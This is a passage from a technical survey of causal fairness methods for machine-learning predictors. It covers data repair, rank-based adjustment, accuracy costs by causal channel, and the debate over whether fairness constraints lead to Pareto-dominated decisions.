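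The closest standard database constraint is called a multivalued dependency. In the admissions case, it means that if a department's records include a man and a rejected applicant, they must include a rejected man. This rule doesn't account for how often each kind of record occurs, so Capuchin numbers the copies of identical records to make repairs reflect frequencies too.

Suppose five women and two men applied to a physics department, which admitted three of the women and both men. The table shows four repairs that would make admission independent of sex within the department.

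| Repair | Women admitted | Women rejected | Men admitted | Men rejected | Records changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete both men | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Delete both rejected women | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Add an admitted woman and a rejected man | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Delete an admitted woman and an admitted man, add a rejected man | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

No single change is enough, so the first three repairs are all as small as possible. But classifiers trained on them would learn admission rates of 60%, 100% and 67% respectively, and requiring the fewest changes doesn't determine which is right. Deleting both men satisfies the constraint only because no men are left to compare. Salimi and colleagues illustrate their method with the same counts and arrive at the last repair, which makes one more change than necessary.

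Capuchin offers three algorithms:

- **MaxSAT** turns the repair into a logic puzzle with a yes-or-no variable for each record that the repaired data might contain. Hard rules enforce the independence, while soft rules ask for every original record to stay and for no new ones to appear. A solver obeys all the hard rules and as many soft ones as possible.
- **Matrix factorisation** replaces each department's table of counts with the nearest table in which men and women have the same admission rate.
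- **Independent coupling** keeps the number of applicants of each sex and the total number admitted, and gives both sexes the department's overall rate. In physics this is 5 out of 7, or 71%.

Independent coupling gives the strongest guarantee for new applicants because it preserves the mix of people at each value of the allowed variables. The other two algorithms change this mix, so their guarantees are only approximate.

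In the running example, where the score is allowed, independent coupling would keep the average performance at each score but remove the difference between the groups at that score. The best straight-line fit to the repaired data is therefore P2, not P3. The repair produces conditional independence, but the score still carries half of the forbidden direct effect.

#### Results on the census data

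In the Adult data, Salimi and colleagues treated attributes such as working hours, occupation, age and education as allowed, and marital status as disallowed. They measured discrimination by comparing the odds of a high-income prediction for men and women with the same allowed attributes. A partial repair with MaxSAT removed almost half of this discrimination and lowered accuracy by only 1%.

Fuller repairs reduced discrimination about as much as leaving sex and marital status out of the model, and produced considerably more accurate classifiers. Salimi and colleagues attribute the extra accuracy to the repair enforcing independence only approximately. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from dependence that the repair left in place, so the comparison slightly favours Capuchin. The remaining discrimination mostly favoured women.

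The Adult data also have a flaw that affects every study in this section that uses them. They record household income for married people and include more married men than married women, so part of the apparent income gap between the sexes is an artifact of how the data were recorded.

A second comparison shows that enforcing the wrong independence condition can make a disparity worse. Salimi and colleagues ran two older methods, which alter data to achieve demographic parity, on a simplified version of the COMPAS data. Both methods narrowed the overall gap between Black and white defendants, but they widened the gap among defendants with the same number of convictions and severity of charge. Some of these increases were small enough to be chance.

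#### Why repair is slow

Salimi and colleagues proved that finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly for every large dataset. But Capuchin can repair each combination of allowed values separately, which lets many computers share the work. The algorithms took 12 to 40 seconds on 48,000 census records with ten attributes.

Capuchin sometimes failed on larger datasets when Zheng and colleagues tested it in 2025. The MaxSAT version did not finish within eight hours on census data with 28 attributes, even with 32 parallel processes. The matrix factorisation version processed that dataset but ran out of memory on 60 million artificial records with 20 attributes.

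### Drawing a new dataset

Zheng and colleagues also object that a repair can distort relationships that were never unfair. In their example, an employer hires more men than women for manual labour, regardless of strength. A repair might make strength explain this pattern by altering the records until all the men are strong and all the women are weak, which would be absurd.

Their method, CausalPre, draws a new dataset instead. It keeps the joint distribution of the inputs and changes only how the outcome depends on them. It draws each new record's outcome at random from the distribution of outcomes among people with the same allowed attributes and the same neutral attributes, if there are any, which have no bearing on fairness. In the physics department, the proportions of women and men would stay the same, and each applicant would have a 5 in 7 chance of admission. Like independent coupling,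 this leads to P2 in the running example.

Estimating the distribution of the inputs is the hard part, because twenty attributes with ten values each have 10^20 possible combinations, far more than any dataset could cover. CausalPre therefore puts closely related attributes into small, overlapping groups, estimates the distribution within each group and links the groups through the attributes they share. Choosing the best groups is also NP-hard, so CausalPre uses a good grouping that it can find quickly.

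Zheng and colleagues tested the method on Adult, COMPAS and Census-KDD, a larger census dataset with 196,130 records. They trained three kinds of classifier on the new data and tested them on unaltered records. On Census-KDD, discrimination among people with the same allowed attributes fell by 77% for logistic regression, 69% for a random forest and 59% for a neural network. AUC fell by less than 0.7%, and the processing took under two minutes. On Adult, AUC was on average 1.67% higher than with Capuchin's matrix factorisation, and fairness was similar or better.

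The spread from 77% to 59% weakens one selling point of these methods, that an organisation can clean its data once and train any model on it. Zheng and colleagues attribute the spread to more powerful models picking up finer correlations, including accidental ones. An auditor would therefore still have to test each model.

They also tried mixing the fair distribution with the original one to recover some accuracy. This worked on COMPAS, but on the two census datasets, where sex and race are more closely tied to income, discrimination could persist even when the original distribution made up only 1% of the mixture.

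#### Unclear and missing attributes

CausalPre requires a list of the allowed attributes, and it can use only those in the dataset. In 2026, Zheng and colleagues published its successor, the hidden-variable method LatentPre, for cases where it is unclear whether an attribute such as zip code is allowed, or where an allowed attribute such as resilience is missing from the dataset.

LatentPre estimates the hidden attribute by calculating how probable each of its values is for each record, refitting the distributions using those probabilities, and repeating both steps until the results settle. The data can determine the hidden attribute only under certain conditions. To meet them, LatentPre splits the disallowed attributes that directly affect the outcome into two sets and removes the dependence between the sets, which distorts the data somewhat.

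Zheng and colleagues simulated unclear attributes by relabelling useful ones as disallowed, and missing attributes by deleting useful ones. They did this to one attribute in Adult, one in COMPAS and six in Census-KDD. The table compares LatentPre with no processing.

| Dataset | Discrimination, unclear attributes | AUC, unclear attributes | Discrimination, missing attributes | AUC, missing attributes |
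|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | −80% | −0.2% | −75% | −0.4% |
| COMPAS | −46% | −0.5% | −50% | −0.3% |
| Census-KDD | −77% | −4.2% | −83% | −2.6% |

Even in the worst case, the Census-KDD dataset with unclear attributes, AUC was 2.2% higher than with the best competing method. Statistical tests detected no dependence between the hidden attribute and sex or race.

These results are encouraging about missing information but less so about unclear labels. The researchers had originally considered the relabelled attributes acceptable, so recovering their information was legitimate. The experiment can't show what LatentPre would recover from an attribute that should be disallowed.

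### Adjusting by rank

Subtracting a fixed amount from each score gave the wrong answer when scores were more spread out in group 1. Quantile-preserving adaptation, which Drago Plečko and Nicolai Meinshausen proposed in 2020, instead replaces a person's score with the score at the same rank in the baseline group. In the earlier example, someone in group 1 with a score of 4 was one standard deviation above the group's average, which is the 84th percentile if the noise is normal. The score at the 84th percentile in group 0 is 1, which is the right answer, whereas subtraction gave 2.

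In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) apply a rank adjustment to finished predictions, so the method can be used on a model that can't be retrained. In their example, a school predicts students' grades. Each student has an ability V, which is independent of group membership. Coursework depends on ability, group and chance events, such as a noisy neighbour the night before a deadline.

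In this version of counterfactual fairness, switching a student's group also means redrawing the chance events. A predictor then satisfies the requirement if and only if, among students of equal ability, its predictions have the same distribution in every group. This is conditional parity with V in place of M.

For a student in group a with ability v and an original prediction f, the fair prediction is

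f_fair = Σ_g P(A = g) × Q_{g,v}(F_{a,v}(f)).

F_{a,v}(f) is the share of students with ability v in the student's own group whose predictions are no higher than f. Q_{g,v} turns this rank into the prediction at the same rank among students with ability v in group g. For example, suppose the predictions for girls of a certain ability are 60, 65 and 70, and those for equally able boys are 66, 73 and 80. If the groups are the same size, the middle girl and the middle boy both receive (65 + 73) / 2 = 69.

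The formula takes an average because this gives the groups the same distribution of predictions with the smallest possible increase in squared error. This result comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least movement. In the running example, let U represent ability. P1 predicts U for group 0 and 3 + U for group 1, and averaging the two gives P4 again.

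Ability is continuous, so Generali Lince and colleagues sort students into intervals of similar ability. With a suitable number of intervals, the guaranteed limit on the remaining unfairness shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of students used for the adjustment, so halving the limit takes about eight times as many students. The researchers also prove that no method can estimate the ideal fair predictor at a faster rate without stronger assumptions.

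They tested the method on records of more than 21,000 US law students, using race, admission test scores and college grades to predict first-year grades. They estimated ability with a structural causal model and, separately, with a neural network. The table compares the rank adjustment with two other predictors, one that uses only estimated ability and one that enforces demographic parity. The original predictor has a value of 1 in every column.

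| Estimate of ability | Method | Prediction error | Unfairness at equal ability | Overall gap between races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural model | Ability only | 1.086 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| | Demographic parity | 1.052 | 0.0880 | 0.0046 |
| | Rank adjustment | 1.054 | 0.0091 | 0.0015 |
| Neural network | Ability only | 1.003 | 0.400 | 0.687 |
| | Demographic parity | 1.024 | 16.6 | 0.0068 |
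| | Rank adjustment | 1.002 | 0.200 | 0.769 |

With the structural model, the rank adjustment removed 99% of the unfairness and increased the error by about 5%. With the neural network, it removed 80% of the unfairness but left 77% of the overall gap, probably because the network's estimate of ability still contained information about race. Treating students with equal estimates alike would then preserve most of the difference between the groups. Generali Lince and colleagues acknowledge that bias may persist in this case. The choice between the two estimates of ability mattered far more than the choice of adjustment.

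### The corrected person as a product of the model

A common objection to all these corrections is that the corrected version of a person exists only in the model. Salimi and colleagues write more generally that nobody can estimate individual counterfactuals from data.

In the earlier variant of the running example, where the noise changes sign in group 1, an applicant in group 1 with a score of 3 would have scored −1 in group 0. Subtraction and rank matching both give a corrected score of 1, because they assume that people would keep their position if they changed groups.

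This is a strong objection to telling an applicant what their score "would have been". It is a weaker objection to the correction's effect on groups, because predictions based on the corrected scores satisfy demographic parity in either version.

A designer could also defend rank matching without mentioning counterfactuals, by arguing that people who rank equally high in their own groups should be treated the same. Generali Lince and colleagues describe their adjustment in much this way. As with P4, its fairness depends on whether the gap between the groups comes from a biased test or from a real difference in skill.

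Repairing the training data raises a milder version of the problem, because the repair can add people who never applied, such as the rejected man in the physics records. But the trained classifier judges real applicants by their real features, so nobody has to accept a rewritten score.

### Using the protected attribute at decision time

Correcting a score by subtracting 2A requires the decision-maker to know each applicant's group and to treat applicants with equal scores differently because of it. In 1991 the US Congress amended Title VII to forbid employers from adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer who used P4 to rank job applicants by test score would be doing something very close to what the amendment forbids, even if the purpose was to correct a biased test.

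The difficulty arises only when a mediator needs correcting. If only the direct arrow is forbidden, the averaged correction is P3, which doesn't use the applicant's group. Generali Lince and colleagues' adjustment does require the group, both to find a student's rank and to estimate ability.

Capuchin and CausalPre need the protected attribute only while they prepare the training data. A designer can leave it out of the model, because in properly repaired data it doesn't help predict the outcome once the allowed attributes are known. Salimi and colleagues kept sex as an input in their experiments, but the method doesn't require this.

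Some organisations don't record the protected attribute. For these cases, *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Lin and Booth, 2026) proposes inferring it. The method looks for clusters in features that seem to be related to the attribute and calculates the probability that each person belongs to each cluster. It then regresses every feature on these probabilities and predicts from the residuals. In the running example with normal noise, a score of 3 would give someone a 98% probability of belonging to group 1.

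The clusters may not correspond to race or sex. Two clusters of test scores could instead separate applicants who took a preparation course from those who didn't, and the method would then remove the effect of the course. Inferring each applicant's group may not solve the legal problem either, since the employer would still be adjusting scores based on a guess about that group.

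## What the constraints cost

Closing a channel usually makes predictions less accurate, because the designer gives up information about the outcome. According to Plečko and Bareinboim, organisations in some European Court of Justice cases have used a large enough loss of accuracy to justify a disputed practice.

### The errors of the five predictors

In the running example, we can calculate exactly how much the constraints increase a predictor's mean squared error, which is the average of (Y − prediction)². Performance is Y = 3A + U + V, and subtracting each prediction from it gives the errors in the table. Each error averages zero, so its mean square equals its variance. A has variance 0.25, and U and V each have variance 1.

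| Predictor | Y minus the prediction | Mean squared error | Predicted gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 = A + M | V | 1 | 3 |
| P2 = 0.25 + 1.25M | 0.5(A − 0.5) − 0.25U + V | 1.125 | 2.5 |
| P3 = 0.5 + M | (A − 0.5) + V | 1.25 | 2 |
| P4 = 1.5 + (M − 2A) | 3(A − 0.5) + V | 3.25 | 0 |
| P5 = 1.5 | 3(A − 0.5) + U + V | 4.25 | 0 |

For P2, the calculation is 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.0625 × 1 + 1 = 1.125.

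P1's error comes only from V, which nobody can predict from the group and the score. P3 leaves out the direct effect of the group, so on average it predicts half a point too much for group 0 and half a point too little for group 1. This adds 0.25 to the error. P2 adds only 0.125, because it uses the score as a clue to group membership. A designer who moves from P2 to P3 to stop that inference adds another 0.125 to the error.

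Forbidding the path through the score increases the error far more. P4 removes the whole 3-point difference between the groups, so its predictions are on average 1.5 points too high for group 0 and 1.5 points too low for group 1. P5 also discards U, all the information the score gives about the individual. This adds another 1 to the mean squared error without narrowing the gap further, but under P5 nobody loses points for belonging to group 1. The typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is 1 for P1, 1.12 for P3, 1.80 for P4 and 2.06 for P5.

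### Excess loss by channel

Plečko and Bareinboim define the path-specific excess loss as the increase in error from removing one more channel. Let L(S) be the error of the best predictor that removes the channels in S and, under their matching rule, gives every other channel the same effect it has on the real outcome. The excess loss of moving from S to a larger set S′ is L(S′) − L(S).

| Channels removed | Predictor | Error | Gap |
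|---|---|---|---|
| None | P1 = A + M | 1 | 3 |
| Direct | P3 = 0.5 + M | 1.25 | 2 |
| Through the score | 1 + A | 3 | 1 |
| Both | P5 = 1.5 | 4.25 | 0 |

The total excess loss is 4.25 − 1 = 3.25. If the designer removes the direct channel first, that step adds 0.25 to the loss and removing the score channel then adds 3. If the designer removes the score channel first, that step adds 2 and removing the direct channel then adds 1.25. The order matters because both channels favour group 1, so the errors from removing them add up before they are squared.

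To get a single figure for each channel, Plečko and Bareinboim average its cost over all possible orders, of which there are six for the direct, indirect and spurious channels. They prove that this average is the Shapley value, which is used in game theory to divide a joint cost among the players who caused it. In the running example, the direct channel's share is (0.25 + 1.25) / 2 = 0.75, and the score channel's share is (3 + 2) / 2 = 2.5.

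Their causal fairness-utility ratio divides the average change in the gap by the average excess loss. Removing the direct channel narrows the gap by 1 point, so its ratio is 1/0.75, or about 1.33 points of gap per unit of error. For the score channel the ratio is 2/2.5 = 0.8. (Plečko and Bareinboim give these ratios a minus sign because the gap shrinks.)

The averages can hide an increase in error when the channels work in opposite directions. Suppose that performance is Y = M − 2A + V, so the two groups perform equally well on average. The error is 1 with no channel removed, 2 without the direct channel, 3 without the score channel and 2 without either. Removing the direct channel raises the error by 1 if it comes first but lowers it by 1 if it comes second, so its average excess loss is zero. Yet a regulator who forbids only the direct channel would double the error and open a gap of 2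 points between the groups. A regulator should therefore ask for the excess loss from the particular step proposed as well as the average.

The total excess loss of 3.25 is also more than is needed to close the gap. P4 closes it with an excess loss of 2.25, but it does so by using one channel to offset the other, which the matching rule doesn't permit.

### An error in the published example

Plečko and Bareinboim introduce their method with a linear model of the same shape as the running example:

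M = βA + U, Y = αA + γM + V,

where U has variance σ². Their predictors have no intercept, so the fully constrained one is always 0. Its excess loss over the best predictor, αA + γM, is therefore

E[(αA + γM)²] = E[((α + γβ)A + γU)²] = (α + γβ)²/2 + γ²σ².

Expanding the square gives a cross term of αγβ. The paper has αγβ/2 because its appendix replaces the average of A × M with the average of A times the average of M, which would be right only if the two were uncorrelated. With the running example's values (α = γ = σ² = 1 and β = 2), the correct excess loss is 5.5, while the printed formula gives 4.5. Adding an intercept would halve the first term and lower the correct figure to the 3.25 calculated above.

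The printed ratios need correcting too. Removing the direct channel first narrows the gap by α at a cost of α²/2, so the ratio is −2/α, not −1/α. For the indirect channel, the conference paper and Plečko and Bareinboim's technical report of May 2024 print different formulas. The correct one is

−2βγ / (γ²β² + 2αγβ + 2γ²σ²).

These slips don't affect the general result that the steps add up to the total, or the results on real data, which come directly from the errors of trained networks.

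### Results on real data

Plečko and Bareinboim trained networks for every combination of removed channels on three datasets. The table gives approximate results. The census figures come from the technical report, which shows the loss from each step. The salary predictions are on a logarithmic scale, and the losses for the other two datasets are in points of AUC.

| Dataset and attribute | Channel removed | Increase in loss | Change in the gap |
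|---|---|---|---|
| Census salaries, sex | Direct | about 0 | narrows by 0.2 |
| | Through family status, education and work | 0.06 to 0.07 | narrows by 0.15 |
| | Spurious | 0.02 to 0.03 | widens by 0.06 |
| COMPAS, race | Direct | about 0 | about 0 |
| | Through criminal record and charge | 12 points | narrows by 5 points |
| | Spurious | 6 points | narrows by 3 points |
| Credit-card default, sex | Direct | about 0 | about 0 |
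| | Through education, employment and finances | 5 points | narrows by 1.5 points |
| | Spurious | about 0 | about 0 |

In the salary data, removing the direct effect of sex closes more of the gap than any other step and barely reduces predictive performance, so an employer would have a hard time arguing that it needed that channel. In the COMPAS data, the direct channel hardly matters, and almost all the loss in performance comes from giving up the criminal record, age and sex. Removing all the channels would lower AUC by roughly 18 of the 50 points between guessing and perfect ranking.

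Plečko and Bareinboim imagine what a team would do with each result. The salary team removes only the direct channel. The COMPAS team removes the direct and spurious channels but keeps the criminal record. The bank keeps all its channels, because a regulatory consultant considers customers' spending behaviour a legitimate basis for predicting default. Each team can use the ratio of gap to loss to inform its choice, but somebody still has to decide which channels are acceptable, since removing a legitimate channel might increase the loss only slightly and removing an unlawful one might increase it a lot.

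### Accuracy against a biased record

All these losses in accuracy are measured against the recorded outcome. If the record is biased, a predictor that matches it less closely may be closer to the true outcome.

Suppose Y in the running example is a supervisor's rating. If the direct effect of the group is pure favouritism, with supervisors rating group 1 half a point too high and group 0 half a point too low, true performance is 0.5 + M + V. If the whole gap is favouritism, with ratings 1.5 points too high in group 1 and 1.5 points too low in group 0, true performance is 1.5 + U + V. The table compares the predictors' mean squared errors.

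| Predictor | Against the ratings | Against true performance, if the direct effect is bias | Against true performance, if the whole gap is bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1 | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| P2 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 2.625 |
| P3 | 1.25 | 1 | 2 |
| P4 | 3.25 | 2 | 1 |
| P5 | 4.25 | 3 | 2 |

P1 is best in the first column, P3 in the second and P4 in the third. An employer who has only the ratings can calculate only the first column, and would conclude that fairness makes the predictions worse even when it improves them.

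COMPAS raises this problem in practice, because the recorded outcome depends on who was arrested. Some of the 12 points lost by giving up the criminal record may come from predicting policing less well, rather than crime. But the argument doesn't show that constraints have no downside. Anyone who relies on it needs a reason to think the recorded outcome is biased through the channel that the constraint removes.

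### Whether there has to be a trade-off

Researchers disagree about whether fairness constraints reduce accuracy. One side argues that a designer without a constraint could always choose the constrained predictor, so the best unconstrained predictor must be at least as accurate. In their technical report, Plečko and Bareinboim described fairness and accuracy as "always in a trade-off" when fairness is defined causally. In the conference version, they wrote "almost always", which fits their results better, since removing several of the channels caused no measurable loss of accuracy.

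On the other side, Plečko and Bareinboim cite Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021), who found negligible trade-offs between fairness and accuracy in public-policy applications, and two 2020 papers, by Dutta and colleagues and by Maity and colleagues, which argue that there need not be a trade-off. Plečko and Bareinboim attribute the disagreement to different definitions of fairness. Work that finds no trade-off often uses equalized odds or calibration. Equalized odds permits a perfect predictor, so it reduces accuracy little when good predictions are possible. Calibration permits the most accurate score, and correcting a badly calibrated model may even make the model more accurate.

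Better data can't eliminate the error caused by forbidding a channel that really affects the recorded outcome. Suppose the employer could also measure V, and so predict performance perfectly with A + M + V. This predictor satisfies equalized odds, but it has a direct effect of 1. Removing that effect gives 0.5 + M + V, which has an error of 0.25.

Shi, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error through Subspace Decomposition and Influence Analysis*, compare the combinations of features that predict the outcome with those that predict the protected attribute. If the two sets are completely separate, the designer can remove the second without increasing prediction error. If they overlap, the designer can remove the second set and then restore the shared combinations one at a time. Each restoration lowers the best achievable error or leaves it unchanged, and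 restoring all of them returns the error to its original level. In one version of their procedure, the designer chooses the least unfair model that keeps at least 95% of the original accuracy.

In the running example, the score predicts both group and performance, so deleting it to remove the information about group also removes the information about performance. Deletion also works only if the remaining features are unrelated to the deleted ones. If the employer deleted the score but kept the result of a second, similar test, that result would still predict group.

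### The dominance theorem

Nilforoshan and colleagues argue that causal fairness constraints can lead to decisions that nobody wants, including the people the constraints were meant to protect.

They consider a college with a limited number of places. Each stakeholder values admitting an applicant by the formula

chance of graduating if admitted + λ if the applicant belongs to the target group,

where the target group might be one that has historically been underrepresented. Stakeholders may choose any λ of zero or more, depending on how much they value diversity. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if the college could adopt another policy, with no more places, that every stakeholder prefers.

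The theorem covers a wider class of preferences than this formula. Stakeholders need to agree on whether admitting a given applicant is better than leaving the place empty, and on how applicants rank within each group. They can disagree about how to compare applicants from different groups.

Given such preferences, an undominated policy must admit the highest-ranked applicants in each group, down to a cut-off specific to that group. Otherwise the college could replace an admitted applicant with a higher-ranked one from the same group, and every stakeholder would approve.

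Nilforoshan and colleagues then prove that for almost every distribution of applicants, all policies that satisfy path-specific fairness are strongly Pareto dominated. The same holds for two definitions based on potential outcomes. Counterfactual equalized odds requires equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and among those who wouldn't. Conditional principal fairness also conditions on whether applicants would graduate if rejected.

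#### What "almost every" means

In a talk on the paper, Nilforoshan and colleagues explain the phrase with a test that has three possible scores. The shares of applicants with low, medium and high scores add up to 1, so every possible distribution can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The distributions that allow a fair and undominated policy have zero area, like a line, so a point picked at random would have no chance of being one of them. With infinitely many possible scores, area has no direct equivalent, so the proof uses a generalisation called prevalence.

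The college can adjust only one number, but the fairness definition imposes several conditions. With two groups, the college has two cut-offs, and once it chooses one, the number of places determines the other. A particular distribution of applicants might happen to satisfy all the conditions, but a slight change in that distribution would break at least one.

### A simulated college and a lottery

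To illustrate the theorem, Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants, a third of them in the target group, for a college that can admit half. They used the admissions diagram described earlier, in which the college sees only race and test score. When the distribution is known and the number of possible records is finite, linear programming can find the best policy under each fairness definition. They did this for a stakeholder with λ = 1/4. For each definition, another policy would have produced both more graduates and a more diverse class than the best policy satisfying that definition.

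The result was most extreme for counterfactual fairness and for path-specific fairness that forbids only the path from race through opportunities to the test. Under either definition, the college had to admit every applicant with probability one half, regardless of race or test score.

By their equations, this lottery would admit about 16,700 people from the target group, and about 31,000 of the 50,000 admitted students would graduate. If the college instead admitted the half of each group with the highest test scores, it would admit just as many people from the target group, and roughly 38,500 students would graduate. The college could then have both more target-group students and more graduates than under the lottery by lowering the target group's cut-off slightly and raising the other group's.

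The lottery follows from a short argument. Suppose there are three possible test scores, and an applicant with any one of them might have received any of the three if they had belonged to the other group.

1. Find the combination of group and score with the highest chance of admission, say group 1 with a high score.
2. Counterfactual fairness requires this chance to equal the average chance that the same applicants would have had in group 0.
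3. An average can equal the maximum only if everything in it does. So all three scores in group 0 must have the maximum chance.
4. By the same requirement, each score in group 1 must have a chance equal to an average over group 0, which is again the maximum.

If the college also knows each applicant's age, and race doesn't affect age, it may base admissions on age but nothing else. Few supporters of counterfactual fairness would want a college to admit people by age while ignoring their test scores.

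### Testing the theorem on the running example

The lottery result requires the counterfactual score to be uncertain. Nilforoshan and colleagues point out that the result fails if race changes every score by the same constant, as it does in the running example. An employer can then add two points to the scores of group 0 and select the applicants with the highest adjusted scores. This rule, selection by P4, satisfies counterfactual fairness without being a lottery.

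Suppose the noise is normal and the employer selects half of all applicants with each predictor. A stakeholder's utility is predicted performance, A + M, plus λ for members of group 0.

| Selection by | Group 0's share of places | Average performance of those selected | Best policy for |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 7% | 3.06 | λ = 0 |
| P2 or P3 | 16% | 3.01 | λ = 1 |
| P4 | 50% | 2.30 | λ = 3 |
| P5 (a lottery) | 50% | 1.50 | nobody |

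λ is the amount a stakeholder adds to A + M for everyone in group 0. With λ = 1, the result is M + 1 in both groups, so the stakeholder wants to select by score alone. With λ = 3, the result is U + 3, so the stakeholder wants P4.

Only the lottery is dominated. Selecting by score alone, which closes the direct channel, more than doubles group 0's share of the places and lowers average performance by only 0.05 points. Closing every channel with P4 lowers performance more, but some stakeholders would consider the loss justified.

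This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the utilities of a person's real and counterfactual records vary enough to have a joint density. In the running example, each person's score in one group exactly determines their score in the other, so the assumption fails. Nilforoshan and colleagues regard such exact relations as exceptional, and they are probably right. But the correction methods that subtract a fixed amount or match people by rank assume such a relation. A designer who trusts those methods can therefore reject the theorem's premise, but only by relying on an untestable assumption.

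The theorem also does not apply when only the direct channel is closed, the decision rests on a single score, and higher scores mean better prospects in both groups. It may apply when the decision uses several inputs. Suppose performance depends on M + X in group 0 and on M + 2X in group 1. A rule that ignores the group must rank everyone by the same formula, so it ranks some people wrongly in at least one group. Ranking each group separately could then improve the selection in both.

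### Which definitions the theorem covers

Path-specific fairness compares average decisions among people with the same summary W of what the decision-maker knows. The theorem requires W to have at least two values that both occur in every group. The theorem also covers counterfactual fairness, because a policy that is fair for each set of identical records is also fair for larger sets that combine them.

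As stated, the result doesn't cover constraints on the average over the whole population, such as Nabi and Shpitser's. Nilforoshan and colleagues write that policies under these looser constraints are typically still dominated, but their cut-off argument is weaker here because the constraints impose fewer conditions. Demographic parity, for example, imposes one condition on two groups. A college can meet it by admitting the top 50% of each group, which a stakeholder who values diversity enough would choose anyway.

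The theorem also doesn't cover counterfactual predictive parity, which requires that the same share of rejected applicants in each group would have graduated if admitted. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove dominance for that definition only when graduation chances follow a particular family of distributions and the target group's average is lower.

The theorem has two further limits that matter for regulators. It doesn't quantify how much better the alternative is, so a dominated policy might be only slightly worse for everyone. It also covers only constraints that must hold exactly. If a small change in the applicants breaks the fairness condition by a tiny amount, a regulator who tolerates effects within bounds can still accept the policy.

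Exact constraints can leave hardly any choice, even if we ignore preferences. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) examines policies that must give people the same chance of a treatment, and the same expected outcome, whichever group they belong to. At most one policy can meet both conditions. Suppose that being in group 1 rather than group 0 would raise a person's earnings by $1,000 if they took a training course and lower them by $500 if they didn't. Their expected earnings are the same in both groups only if their chance of a place on the course is exactly one third, however much the course would help.

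### Rights and preferences

The theorem covers only stakeholders who judge a policy entirely by who gets admitted. It therefore doesn't show that someone who believes people have a right not to be treated according to their race would prefer the alternative. On that view, an applicant who lost a place because of race has a complaint even if the policy produced more graduates and a more diverse class, and a majority of stakeholders can't waive that complaint for the applicant.

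The alternatives are also hard to adopt lawfully in the United States because they generally use a separate cut-off for each group. Title VII prohibits separate cut-offs for employment tests, and the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling makes them very difficult to defend in university admissions. If a college can't lawfully adopt an alternative, that alternative is a poor reason to reject a lawful policy.

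Nilforoshan and colleagues would answer that fairness definitions were meant to help disadvantaged groups, and that designers should check whether they do. They recommend including desired outcomes, such as diversity, in the utility function and then choosing the best policy without a separate fairness constraint. They concede that this requires estimating the effects of decisions and agreeing on how much each outcome is worth. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), since revised to include the dominance result, also argues for judging algorithms by their consequences in each context. It states that result more cautiously, saying these definitions "typically" lead to dominated policies.

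Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2023), in *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, observe that constraining a policy already changes the utility function, in effect by setting the utility of forbidden policies to minus infinity. They would rather change it explicitly. They propose calling a utility function fair if a decision-maker who knew all the essential features of an applicant would gain nothing by also learning the protected attribute. They see no reason to choose anything but the best policy under a fair utility function.

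Jørgensen and colleagues' main example is an employer who wants to maximise the number of satisfied customers, which depends on the quality of an employee's work and the hours worked. Parental leave reduces hours, so the employer has an incentive to guess from an application who will take leave. Counterfactual fairness doesn't prevent this, because future leave has no effect on the application, so every policy based on the application satisfies it. They would instead adjust working hours for parental leave in the utility function, which removes the incentive to guess.

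This approach avoids some bad results of constraints, but someone must still judge which features are essential, much as they must choose the allowed variables under a constraint. It also doesn't fully answer the claim of right, because an applicant may object to being judged by race even when the decision-maker's aims are fair.

That claim is strongest for the direct arrow. Many people accept that an employer shouldn't count an applicant's race or sex, and in the running example the rule sacrifices very little. The claim is much weaker as a defence of the lottery. Few people would say applicants have a right to have their test results ignored because those results might have been different had they belonged to another group.
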